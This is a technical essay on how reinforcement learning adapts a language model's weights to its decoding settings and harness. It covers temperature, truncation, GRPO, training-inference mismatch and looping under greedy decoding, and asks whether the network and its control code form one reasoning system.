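# Co-adaptation of network weights and decoding procedure in reinforcement learning, and whether it makes them one reasoning system

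## The network, the code that runs it, and the question of what does the reasoning

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task many times and training makes the better attempts more likely. Each attempt is a piece of text that the neural network produces together with other code. The network scores possible next words, a short program uses the scores to pick each word, and a rule determines when the text ends. In many current systems, a larger program also runs code or searches the web. Training therefore adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its scores, on text that this code helped to make. The weights are fixed once training ends, and the model can do much worse if somebody later changes the code.

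This is a practical nuisance for engineers, and it also bears on the older philosophical problem of where to draw the boundary of a thing that thinks. If the weights have adapted to the code around them, it may be a mistake to credit the reasoning to the network alone. Perhaps the network and the code form one reasoning system. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what each part does, so it helps to go through a single step slowly.

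### From prompt to next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, trace the computation. The network takes all the tokens so far and converts them, layer by layer, into a list of numbers for the last position; call it h. A mechanism called attention lets information from earlier positions flow into h. For every token i on the list the network also has a learned vector w_i and a constant b_i, and the token's score is

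z_i = w_i · h + b_i

These raw scores are called logits. They can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. If the text, the weights and the numerical conditions stay the same, so do the logits.

From here the decoder takes over, the code that turns logits into one chosen token. It usually begins with the softmax function, which converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

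T is the temperature. Suppose a model has just worked out a sum and only three continuations are possible. "Therefore", which leads to a conclusion, has a logit of 2; "Wait", which begins a check of the working, has a logit of 1; and a marker that ends the turn has a logit of 0.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Therefore" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
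| "Wait" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| end of turn | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature roughly halved the chance that the model checks its work, although the network computed the same thing in both cases.

A sampling decoder draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so it would never choose "Wait" here. Many decoders also truncate the list before they draw. Top-p truncation keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it needs for their probabilities to add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities. With p = 0.8 and T = 1, "Therefore" alone falls short of the threshold, so "Wait" stays in and its probability rises to 0.269. At T = 0.5, "Therefore" reaches the threshold alone and "Wait" is removed. The two settings interact, and together they can remove a line of reasoning that the network scored fairly high.

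The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Once "Wait" has been appended, every later set of logits depends on it. Hydari and Iqbal count about 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the draws select one of them.

This continues until a stop rule is met, which happens when the decoder draws an end marker, the text contains a particular string, or the output reaches a length limit. In an agent, a model that acts through tools, generation often resumes after stopping. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes the model as writing text in a prescribed format that names an action. The harness, the program around the network and decoder, parses that text, runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the network again. It also builds the original prompt and decides which parts of a long history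 to keep. The decoder, the stop rule and the harness together make up the control code.

### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning from checkable rewards uses tasks that a program can mark, such as sums with known answers or coding problems with tests. The current model makes several complete attempts at each task. Each attempt, from the prompt to the final reward, is called a rollout, and in agent training it includes the tool calls and their results. A grader scores each rollout. In *SIA* (2026), for instance, a deterministic verifier computes the agent's reward for each task. If two rollouts out of eight earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable in their contexts and the tokens in the failed ones less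 probable. Over many tasks, this shapes the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody has to write the reasoning steps in advance. Training reinforces whatever worked with the decoder, stop rule and harness in use, and the policy gradient, the formula used to adjust the weights, depends on how the decoder drew the tokens.

### What engineers mean by a harness

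Engineers summarize the arrangement as "Agent = Model + Harness". In *Harness Engineering*, a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) credit the slogan's spread to Vivek Trivedy of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Trivedy (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, defines the harness as all the code, configuration and execution logic other than the model. This definition includes the decoder's settings, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists temperature, sampling strategy and token limits among the harness's parts. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* records both this broad use and a narrower one, in which the harness is only the execution layer inside the agent. The narrower use suits the present problem better, because using one word for both picking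 a token and running a test suite would obscure how different those jobs are.

*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) gives a stricter definition. It requires four things at run time: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the context; and at least one control that does not rely on the model's obedience. De Macedo also states that a harness requires neither fine-tuning of the model nor a particular model. A harness attached to an unfamiliar model yesterday therefore qualifies just as fully as one that ran throughout the model's training. This is sensible for engineering, where people want to swap models freely, but it leaves training history out of the definition.

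The slogan also doesn't establish where the reasoning happens. Trivedy writes that the model "contains the intelligence" and that the harness makes it useful. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation of a widely used coding agent, similarly refers to "models that reason and tools that act". These are natural descriptions of a product whose parts people build and replace separately, and neither page argues for them as claims about reasoning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) starts from much the same division but treats the harness as part of the causal system. It argues that a benchmark score doesn't belong to the weights alone, because a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can accomplish.

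Measuring the harness's influence does not settle whether it belongs to the implementing system, the set of physical and computational parts whose joint activity *is* the reasoning. Trivedy reports that LangChain moved its coding agent from the top thirty to the top five on Terminal Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, by changing only the harness. Barbaste and colleagues point instead to Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of roughly 100 lines whose results on a standard set of software repairs fall in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger, though the models and dates differ. The electricity supply also has a large influence on the reasoning, but nobody counts the power station as part of it, so even a large influence would not show that the harness belongs to the implementing system.

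### Three candidate answers

The narrowest answer is that the network alone does the reasoning. Nearly all the computation happens there, and so does the learning, whereas a programmer can replace the decoder in an afternoon. The network also carries more information from one step to the next than the text does. For each token, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, which later steps read through attention. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, calculate that in Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. They also cite work on how Anthropic's model Claude wrote a rhyming couplet. An internal feature for the rhyme word "rabbit" was already active before the second line began, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If reasoning consists in states of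 that kind acting on one another, the decoder contributes to it only by choosing tokens.

But that choice is essential to a long chain of reasoning. One pass through the network produces only a list of scores, so a chain thousands of tokens long requires something to pick tokens and feed them back. The network and its decoder are the smallest system that can produce such a chain, which is the argument for counting them together as the reasoner. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers a view close to this one self-evident, and identifies what people talk to with the weights, the conversational context and the inference algorithm.

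A comparison in the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* makes the decoder look more marginal. A person lists five things to do, gives each a weight (eat a pizza 50%, go for a walk 10%), lets a random device choose, and does whatever comes up. The post argues that the person who goes for the walk is still continuous with the person who wrote the list. The comparison probably understates the decoder's role, which weakens any further conclusion that the decoder is no part of the reasoner, just as the device is no part of the person. Ordinary dice leave the weights on the list alone, while temperature and truncation change them. If the dice deleted every option below a threshold, the person would never do the less likely things on the list.

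The widest of the three answers is that the reasoning is done by the whole loop of network, decoder, stop rule, harness and the tools the harness runs. An agent that repairs software runs the tests, reads the errors and changes its plan because of them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) defends a view of this sort. It draws on Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which locates thinking across people, instruments and shared practices, and it locates an agent's "operative intelligence" across parameters, memory stores, tools and runtime constraints. A formal model in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a small example of why the harness might matter this much. An agent's commitment to privacy may be stored in external memory, but it is inactive until the harness puts it into the context.

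The wide answer makes it hard to decide where to stop. If the harness counts because its output shapes the next step, then a web page the agent reads would seem to count too, and so would the user who typed the request. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on whether to choose the model, the system or the environment as the unit.

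### Chalmers and the conversation thread

Looking beyond the weights has precedent in philosophy. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, first posted in November 2025, David Chalmers argues that the partner in a conversation with a chatbot is a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function that stays the same while a conversation develops, and it behaves very differently from one context to another. He also rejects any particular piece of hardware, because one conversation may run in New York, then Texas, then California, and each machine serves many conversations at once. A better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, on whatever hardware. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, and the partner appears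 to carry on.

Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of instances each of which receives the conversation history of the one before. He compares it to a shopping cart on Amazon's website. Many machines implement the cart and it is not identical with any of them, but it is still real, and shoppers can put things in it.

Beckmann and Butlin would draw the boundary at the virtual instance. When the service switches models, the new one cannot use the old one's keys and values and must build its own from the transcript. The plan to end on "rabbit" may be lost, and the line may end on another word. They take this to suggest two successive minds. Jonathan Birch denies that there is any persisting partner, because only a textual record connects the steps. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch looks for the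 character in the wrong place. They hold that it emerges between the user and the model, which is a wider boundary than Chalmers draws.

This all concerns who the partner is, which is not quite the same question as what implements a piece of reasoning. A thread could run at any temperature, but it depends on control code, because one instance succeeds another only when software passes the history along. That dependence alone doesn't make the software part of the partner, just as carrying letters doesn't make a postal service a party to them. The thread view makes it reasonable to look beyond the weights, but it gives no rule for deciding which code to include.

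Shared training might be a reason to count the network and the code that runs it as one system. Congdon discusses a similar idea for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a different subset of their weights. He suggests one could argue that the subsets form a unit because they were trained together, but he doubts this because he expects that two unrelated models taking turns token by token would also write coherent text. Coherent text is a weak test, though, and weights and control code can depend on each other more closely than it requires. Trivedy reports that developers now train coding models with the harness in the loop, and that changing a tool's logic can then make the model perform worse.

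If the parts fit each other that closely, perhaps they should count as one system. This report calls that the integration argument. Nobody seems to have published it in full for language models, though elements of it appear in machine-learning experiments and in philosophical work on tools and their users. The argument depends on the fit being real, which has to be tested separately for the decoder, the stop rule and the harness. A harder question is whether training the parts together gives any reason to think that more than the weights does the reasoning, or only shows the conditions under which the weights work well.

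## How sampling enters reinforcement learning

The decoder's effect on training has an exact formula, so it is the easiest place to see how weights come to fit the code around them. Begin with a single token. If R(a) is the reward that follows when the decoder draws token a, the expected reward is

J = Σ_a p(a) R(a)

where p(a) is the decoder's probability, with the temperature already applied. Take the earlier example of "Therefore", "Wait" and the end marker, and suppose that "Wait" always leads to the right answer, "Therefore" does so one time in five, and ending the turn never does. Then J is 0.378 at T = 1 and 0.290 at T = 0.5. The weights are the same in both cases. The quantity that training raises is therefore a property of the network and its sampler together, and the network alone has no expected reward until somebody says how to draw from its scores.

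To raise J, training needs to know how J changes with the weights. The slope of p(a) equals p(a) times the slope of log p(a), so

∇J = Σ_a p(a) R(a) ∇log p(a)

This is an average over the decoder's own draws, which means that a program can estimate it by drawing tokens and multiplying each reward by ∇log p(a). The method is called REINFORCE, and it is the simplest policy gradient. For softmax sampling, log p(a) is z_a/T minus the logarithm of Σ_j exp(z_j/T). Differentiating with respect to the logit z_i gives

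∂log p(a)/∂z_i = (1/T)(1[i = a] − p(i))

where 1[i = a] is 1 for the token that came up and 0 for every other token. Say the decoder draws "Wait" at T = 1 and the rollout scores 0.75 above average. The update pushes the logit of "Wait" up by 0.57 units, "Therefore" down by 0.50 and the end marker down by 0.07, all multiplied by the learning rate. At T = 0.5 the same draw with the same reward gives pushes of 1.32, 1.30 and 0.02. For a whole rollout, training adds up such terms over all the tokens and passes them back through the network to the weights.

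Averaging over all possible draws gives a formula that is useful later:

∂J/∂z_i = (1/T) p(i) (R(i) − J)

If token i earns more reward than average, training raises its logit in proportion to p(i), the probability that the decoder draws it. If the decoder never draws the token, p(i) is zero and the logit doesn't change.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇log p(a) averages to zero over the decoder's draws. It does make the estimate less noisy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and many developers now use, takes the constant from the other attempts at the same task. As Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, set it out, rollout i receives the advantage

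A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the earlier case of two successes in eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training often makes several updates from one batch, by which time the weights have moved away from those that produced it. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio ρ = π_new(a)/π_old(a), the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. It then maximizes

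min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip keeps ρ within a band, often 20% either side of 1, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability further in the favored direction based on one batch. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no learning signal. Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability that a group contains both successes and failures as 1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G, where q is the probability that one attempt succeeds and G is the group size. Because q depends on the decoder, the decoder affects which tasks provide a learning signal.

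### What the last layer can absorb

Multiplying every logit z_i and the temperature T by the same constant c leaves each ratio z_i/T unchanged, so every probability stays the same. The last layer computes the logits as w_i · h + b_i, so multiplying every w_i and b_i by c multiplies every logit by c. Sampling a network at T = 0.5 is therefore equivalent to doubling its last-layer weights and biases and sampling at T = 1. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) used this equivalence in an experiment in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. To make a model's output more varied at the start of training, they divided a scaling factor near the end of the network by 1.2 and left the decoder unchanged. This divided every logit by 1.2, which had the same effect as raising the temperature to 1.2.

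The equivalence applies to what the network and decoder compute together, but not to how fast they learn, because the gradient carries the factor 1/T. Still, it makes temperature an awkward basis for drawing the reasoner's boundary. A developer could build the temperature into the network's weights before release and remove the setting from the decoder, and no user could tell. It is hard to believe that this would move part of the reasoner into the network.

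The last layer's weights can reproduce the effect of temperature, but not of greedy decoding or top-p truncation. A softmax over finite logits gives every token some probability, while both of these rules give most tokens exactly zero. Sampling approaches greedy decoding as the logits are scaled up, but no finite scale reaches it. Top-p also has to sort and sum the probabilities at every position, which multiplying by a constant cannot do.

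### A thousand chances to fail

A toy case shows how strongly a long rollout depends on temperature. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, each of them a choice between a right token and a fatal one, and a single fatal token ruins the answer. If the right token's logit is higher by g, the fatal token has probability 1/(1 + exp(g/T)), and the answer survives with one minus that probability, raised to the power 1,000. With a gap of 9.16:

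| Temperature | Chance of the fatal token at each step | Chance that the answer survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00002% | nearly 100% |
| 1.0 | 0.011% | 90% |
| 1.2 | 0.048% | 62% |
| 1.5 | 0.22% | 11% |

A rise from 0.011% to 0.22% is hard to notice in a single token, but over a thousand tokens it turns a reliable model into one that nearly always fails.

The same arithmetic shows how the training temperature affects the weights. To survive 90% of the time, the network needs a gap of 13.74 at T = 1.5 but only 5.5 at T = 0.6. A network that trained at 0.6 and stopped at a gap of 5.5 would survive less than 2% of the time at T = 1. Sampling at a low temperature also removes most of the training signal that would widen the gap further. With a gap of 9.16 and groups of eight, about 57% of groups are mixed at T = 1. At T = 0.6 only about 0.2% are, because almost every attempt succeeds, so GRPO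 rarely has a failure to compare with the successes.

The toy case predicts harm only from temperatures higher than the one used in training, because its top-ranked token is always right, so lowering the temperature can only help. In real models, the token that starts a useful check may rank second, as "Wait" does in the earlier example, and a low temperature may also lead the model into a loop. The toy case also leaves out everything the network learned before reinforcement learning began, which accounts for much of the gap in practice. It is most useful for showing how small errors compound.

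### Tokens that the decoder never draws

Truncation affects training differently. A token outside the kept set never appears in a rollout, so it can never lead to a failure, and training never penalizes it directly. If the right token leads by only 3 logits at each of the thousand choices in the earlier example, its probability is 0.953, so top-p at 0.95 keeps it alone and every answer survives. The rewards are then all equal, and no gradient widens the lead. Without truncation, an answer from the same network would survive with a probability of about 10⁻²¹, because the network never learned to avoid the fatal token that the decoder had been removing.

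The training code determines what happens to tokens while they are excluded. If it renormalizes over the kept tokens, it differentiates μ, the truncated distribution that produced the rollouts, rather than π, the network's full softmax, and the gradient on an excluded token's logit is exactly zero. *Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on stabilizing reinforcement learning, describes one way to do this, which is to record which tokens the decoder kept and set all other logits to minus infinity inside the trainer.

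If the code differentiates π instead, the logits of excluded tokens do change. Every failed rollout lowers the logits of its own tokens and raises those of all the alternatives, including those the decoder would never have drawn. Every success does the reverse. Wang and colleagues prove that adding a constant c to all advantages then shifts the logits, on average, by an amount proportional to c(μ − π). For an excluded token μ is zero, so its logit falls when c is positive and rises when c is negative. The advantages in a group sum to zero, but long answers fail more often and contain more tokens, so failures carry more weight in a sum over tokens, and the net effect is to raise the logits of excluded tokens.

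The experiments trained a network of two billion weights on mathematics, sampling with top-k 20 (only the twenty most probable tokens) and then top-p 0.95. Answers that ran over the length limit counted as failures. When the trainer did not renormalize over the kept tokens, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. When it did, accuracy rose to about 69% after 100 steps.

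The choice of sampler in training also changes the result when training does not collapse. Li and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight coding model with different top-k limits, then tested every version with one fixed decoder. After 150 million generated tokens, the versions trained on the full vocabulary solved 18.3% of the validation problems, those trained with k = 10 solved 21.5%, and those trained with k = 20 solved 23.4%. The evidence is too weak to conclude that the k = 20 versions did best because they matched the fixed decoder, which also used k = 20. Each setting had three runs, the figures are interpolated between widely spaced tests, and the gap between k = 10 and k = 20 is within the spread of the runs. The fixed decoder also differed from the training samplers in temperature and top-p.

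Training with truncated sampling may be less common than these studies suggest. Wang and colleagues classified 105 technical reports and public recipes by how they sampled during training. Fifty did not disclose this. Of the other 55, 46 sampled from the full vocabulary and used the same temperature in the sampler and the trainer. The settings developers often recommend with open models, such as top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, are evaluation settings. In the disclosed cases, the weights have therefore usually adapted to plain softmax sampling, one of the simplest decoders, although people often run the models with a different decoder.

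### Drawing from one distribution, training for another

Training can adapt the weights to one decoder using rollouts from another. Suppose a sampler q draws the tokens, but training should improve a different policy p. Multiplying each term of the gradient by the importance ratio p(a)/q(a) corrects the average. If q draws a token with probability 0.2 and p gives it 0.1, the token appears twice as often as it would under p, so the ratio halves the contribution of each occurrence to the gradient.

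Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, use this freedom. They start each rollout at a temperature of 1.2 and lower it as the answer gets longer, down to 0.1 for their smaller models, on the theory that variety helps most before the answer's direction is set. They still optimize the ordinary softmax policy. Their method improved training on some measures without the correction ratio, but they needed the ratio to keep the gains stable when they scored each model by its worst of sixteen attempts.

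With an exact correction, the weights therefore adapt to the policy that the formula differentiates rather than to whatever sampler was running. The sampler affects only how quickly and how noisily they get there. Truncation is the exception, because a ratio can't reweight tokens that were never sampled. When Wang and colleagues applied exact token-level ratios under truncated sampling, 98% of the unwanted effect remained.

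### Two engines with the same weights

Developers often unintentionally sample from one distribution and train for another. Large training runs use an inference engine to generate rollouts quickly and a separate training engine to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add up long sums in different orders and use different low-level routines. Their rounding errors therefore differ, and they give the same token slightly different probabilities. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an open model with eight billion weights. The inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break.

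The disagreement is worst in mixture-of-experts models, where a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, define the correcting ratio as

k = p/q

where p is the training engine's probability for the sampled token and q the inference engine's, both computed with the weights that produced the rollout. Using k exactly removes the bias in each token's distribution, given the text before it. Unfortunately, on the few tokens where the engines disagree sharply, k can be enormous, and one such token can dominate an update. On a trained mixture-of-experts model, the theoretical bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as with none. Most methods therefore cap the ratio and accept some bias. Yu and colleagues make the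 cap tighter for tokens about which the network is confident, and this gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tested.

Mismatch often accompanies a collapse in training, but so do other problems, and for some time it was unclear which caused which. The zero-mismatch study isolated the effect of mismatch using VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities are bitwise identical to the trainer's. The comparison runs differed only in using vLLM, a standard inference engine. With a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion weights and plain REINFORCE, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined, its training reward falling from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. A smaller model trained with GRPO held a training reward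 of about 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell to about 0.4 or nearly zero, depending on which engine supplied the old probabilities in the ratio ρ.

In the first ten steps of a run with mismatch, 17.3% of the tokens the study checked moved the wrong way, meaning their probability fell after a good result or rose after a bad one. With VeXact, none did. This may be how the damage builds up. The study also found that capping the ratio on single tokens and discarding whole rollouts with too much accumulated mismatch could bring vLLM close to the VeXact result.

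In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude instead that the mismatch is an optimization problem, in which large updates move the weights into regions where rounding matters more. Their four-billion-weight model collapsed at around step 300, and most of the importance corrections they tried only delayed the collapse. The mismatch grew along with gradient noise, and cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed it. Average answer length tripled within a few steps well before the collapse, so they used the timing of that surge to decide when to start repeatedly halving the learning rate. Training then stayed stable.

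The two findings are compatible if collapse requires both numerical disagreement and overly fast learning, since removing either would then prevent it. VeXact kept training stable without any special schedule, so the numerical disagreement was necessary for the collapses in that study. Slowing learning with the schedule can keep the disagreement from growing and is easier than rewriting an engine, but it does not make the disagreement harmless. Both sets of experiments use mathematics problems and models far smaller than the leading ones, but large developers also run into the problem. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), a report on a model for text, images and sound, describes mismatch and randomness rising together until rollouts filled with garbled tokens. The team responded by discarding any rollout in which a single token's probability differed too much between the sampler and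 the trainer.

Training-inference mismatch does its harm during learning, through hundreds of updates that each build on the last. The average disagreement on a token is small, so the mismatch gives no reason to expect a well-trained model to fail on another inference engine. It is sometimes the most dramatic example of weights depending on software, but it is poor evidence that the finished weights and a particular engine form one system.

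### Where the textbook draws the line

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, separates the agent, whose policy assigns probabilities to actions, from its environment. If the actions are tokens, the sampler must be part of the policy, because it applies the temperature and truncation rule that turn logits into probabilities. A program that runs the model's code and returns an error message is part of the environment, which receives the action and determines the next situation.

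Sutton and Barto also offer a rule of thumb that weighs against this seemingly principled reason for including the decoder in the reasoner and leaving the tools out. Under their rule, whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment, even a robot's motors. A network cannot change its own temperature, so by that rule the decoder belongs to the environment too. The mathematics allows this. If we treat the whole list of logits as the action and the drawing of a token as the environment's response, the expected reward is still the same function of the same weights.

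*Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trains a sampler to decide which blanks a diffusion language model fills in. Such a model starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at each step, in any order. The sampler's decisions are the actions, and the network's draw of a token for each blank is part of the environment's response. In ordinary training the network would be the agent, but here it is part of the environment because training adjusts the sampler instead.

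To compute the gradient, a trainer must know the decoder's formula, but it can run a tool as a black box. The probability of a rollout is the product of the decoder's probability for each token and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't contain the weights. The decoder's terms do contain them, so a trainer that uses a different formula from the decoder's gets the gradient wrong, as Wang and colleagues found. Calling the decoder part of the environment would not change this, because the weights would still affect the outcome through the decoder's formula.

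The line is therefore partly a modeling choice and partly a fact about what a trainer has to calculate, and it is a weak guide to what the weights have adapted to. The expected reward depends on both the decoder's behavior and the tool's, so training will fit the weights to both. A network that learns to rely on a calculator has adapted to it, even though the calculator's workings never appear in the gradient.

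### Fitting weights to a chosen procedure

Developers can also fit weights to a decoding procedure on purpose. This adaptation is one-way because the weights change while the procedure stays fixed. An early example is the NLPO algorithm in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). It keeps a second copy of the policy, refreshed periodically, and uses the copy to find the top-p vocabulary at each position. Tokens outside that set get a probability of zero, and the policy learns to choose among the rest. The designers set p in advance and training does not change the top-p rule, although the tokens it admits change each time the copy is refreshed.

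The same approach can target a procedure larger than a single draw. In best-of-N selection, a model makes N attempts and a checker picks one. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and the checker never errs, the procedure succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. Zhuang and colleagues mention work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that builds this quantity, known as pass@k when there are k attempts, into the reward. Its slope with respect to q is N(1 − q)^(N−1), so training emphasizes tasks that the model rarely solves. With eight attempts, the slope is about 5.6 for a task that the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one that it solves 90% of the time. Training for a single attempt would give both tasks a slope of 1. Training for best-of-eight therefore does very little to raise a 90% success rate to 99%, although that improvement would matter to somebody who later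 runs the model once per question.

Changing the training sampler can unintentionally move a model along the same trade-off. Zhuang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model with a higher temperature for tokens where its predictions were uncertain and a lower one for the rest. Compared with training at a constant temperature of 1, this raised average accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, from 9.9% to 11.5%, but lowered the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was right from 51.7% to 40.5%. The new weights are therefore the better choice for a user who wants one answer, but not for one who can check 256.

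## What happens when the sampling settings change after training

If reinforcement learning fits a network's weights to the decoder that drew its rollouts, a different decoder should make the finished model worse. Many reasoning models work well when the decoder samples at a moderate temperature, but under greedy decoding they often repeat the same passage until they run out of tokens, a well-known failure called looping. Looping supports the integration argument only if reinforcement learning causes it, and most of the evidence suggests that an earlier stage of training does.

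### Stuck on one sentence

The fullest measurements come from Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, presented at ICML 2026. They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, collecting 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. They counted an answer as looping if some 30-token string occurred in it at least 20 times, a threshold that ordinary rechecking doesn't meet.

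Most of the models learned to reason by distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate text written by a stronger teacher model.

| Model | Main training in reasoning | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
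| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | distillation from QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | distillation from QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | distillation from an OpenAI model | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | the same, then light reinforcement learning | 45% |

Models looped less at higher temperatures. Within a family, larger models looped less, and most models looped more on hard problems than on easy ones. The Phi-4 models were the exception, because they often generated the answer and then kept repeating a statement that they would now write it out in plain text.

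With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, barely looped. If the student had copied its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would have looped no more often than the teacher, so it must have learned some of them wrongly. Pipis and colleagues propose two ways such errors could cause loops.

### Easy steps, hard steps and old mistakes

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact the other 30%. The restatement is easy to predict, because its words are already in the context. The right step varies from problem to problem, and a weak student may be unable to pick it out from several that look equally plausible. Imitation training then makes the student hedge. If p is the share of restatements and the student can't distinguish n possible steps, the best it can do is to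 give the restatement probability p and each of the steps

(1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the restatement has probability 0.30 and each step only 0.14. Sampling would still pick one of the steps 70% of the time, but greedy decoding picks the restatement, and may well pick it again when the same choice recurs. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. In this example, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause it.

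In one test, small networks were trained from scratch on walks through a star-shaped graph. Each walk began at a start node and moved to a hub, where only one of five paths led to the walk's goal. At every node, the training walks moved forward with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The networks had difficulty learning which path to take at the hub but easily learned to return to the start, and under greedy decoding they went back and forth between the start and the hub.

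The other mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the task, the paths in the training walks were chosen at random from the five available, so a perfect network would give each a probability of 0.2. The trained networks came close, but their small errors persisted through a walk. On successive visits to the hub, the same path had the highest probability 96.7% of the time. Greedy decoding picks the most probable path, so the walk kept going down the same wrong one. Similarly, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake on a divisibility problem, reached a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

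A repetition loop tends to strengthen itself because text that has appeared many times becomes more probable. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) analyzes this using the chance that the model leaves the loop at each repetition. If that chance stayed at 10%, a loop would last 50 repetitions only about 0.5% of the time, but if it fell to 0.1%, the loop would last that long 95% of the time.

### Why raising the temperature only hides the fault

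Raising the temperature makes less probable steps more likely, which often gets the model out of a loop. But the network's logits don't change, so the right step is still less probable than it should be. In a version of the star-graph task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the network's walks at temperature 1 averaged 105.5 steps, against 24.8 for a perfect learner. In the task with five equally likely paths, where the errors were smaller, the averages were 44.7 and 27.7.

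The same fault appears in a real model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which got stuck on a counting problem and kept restating that the letters in each pair go in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its answer at the start of the final loop, sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher, and used GPT-5 to judge which contained a useful insight. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's did. At temperature 1, the counts were eight and 32. The extra randomness helped the student, but it was still far behind the teacher, which continued from the same text.

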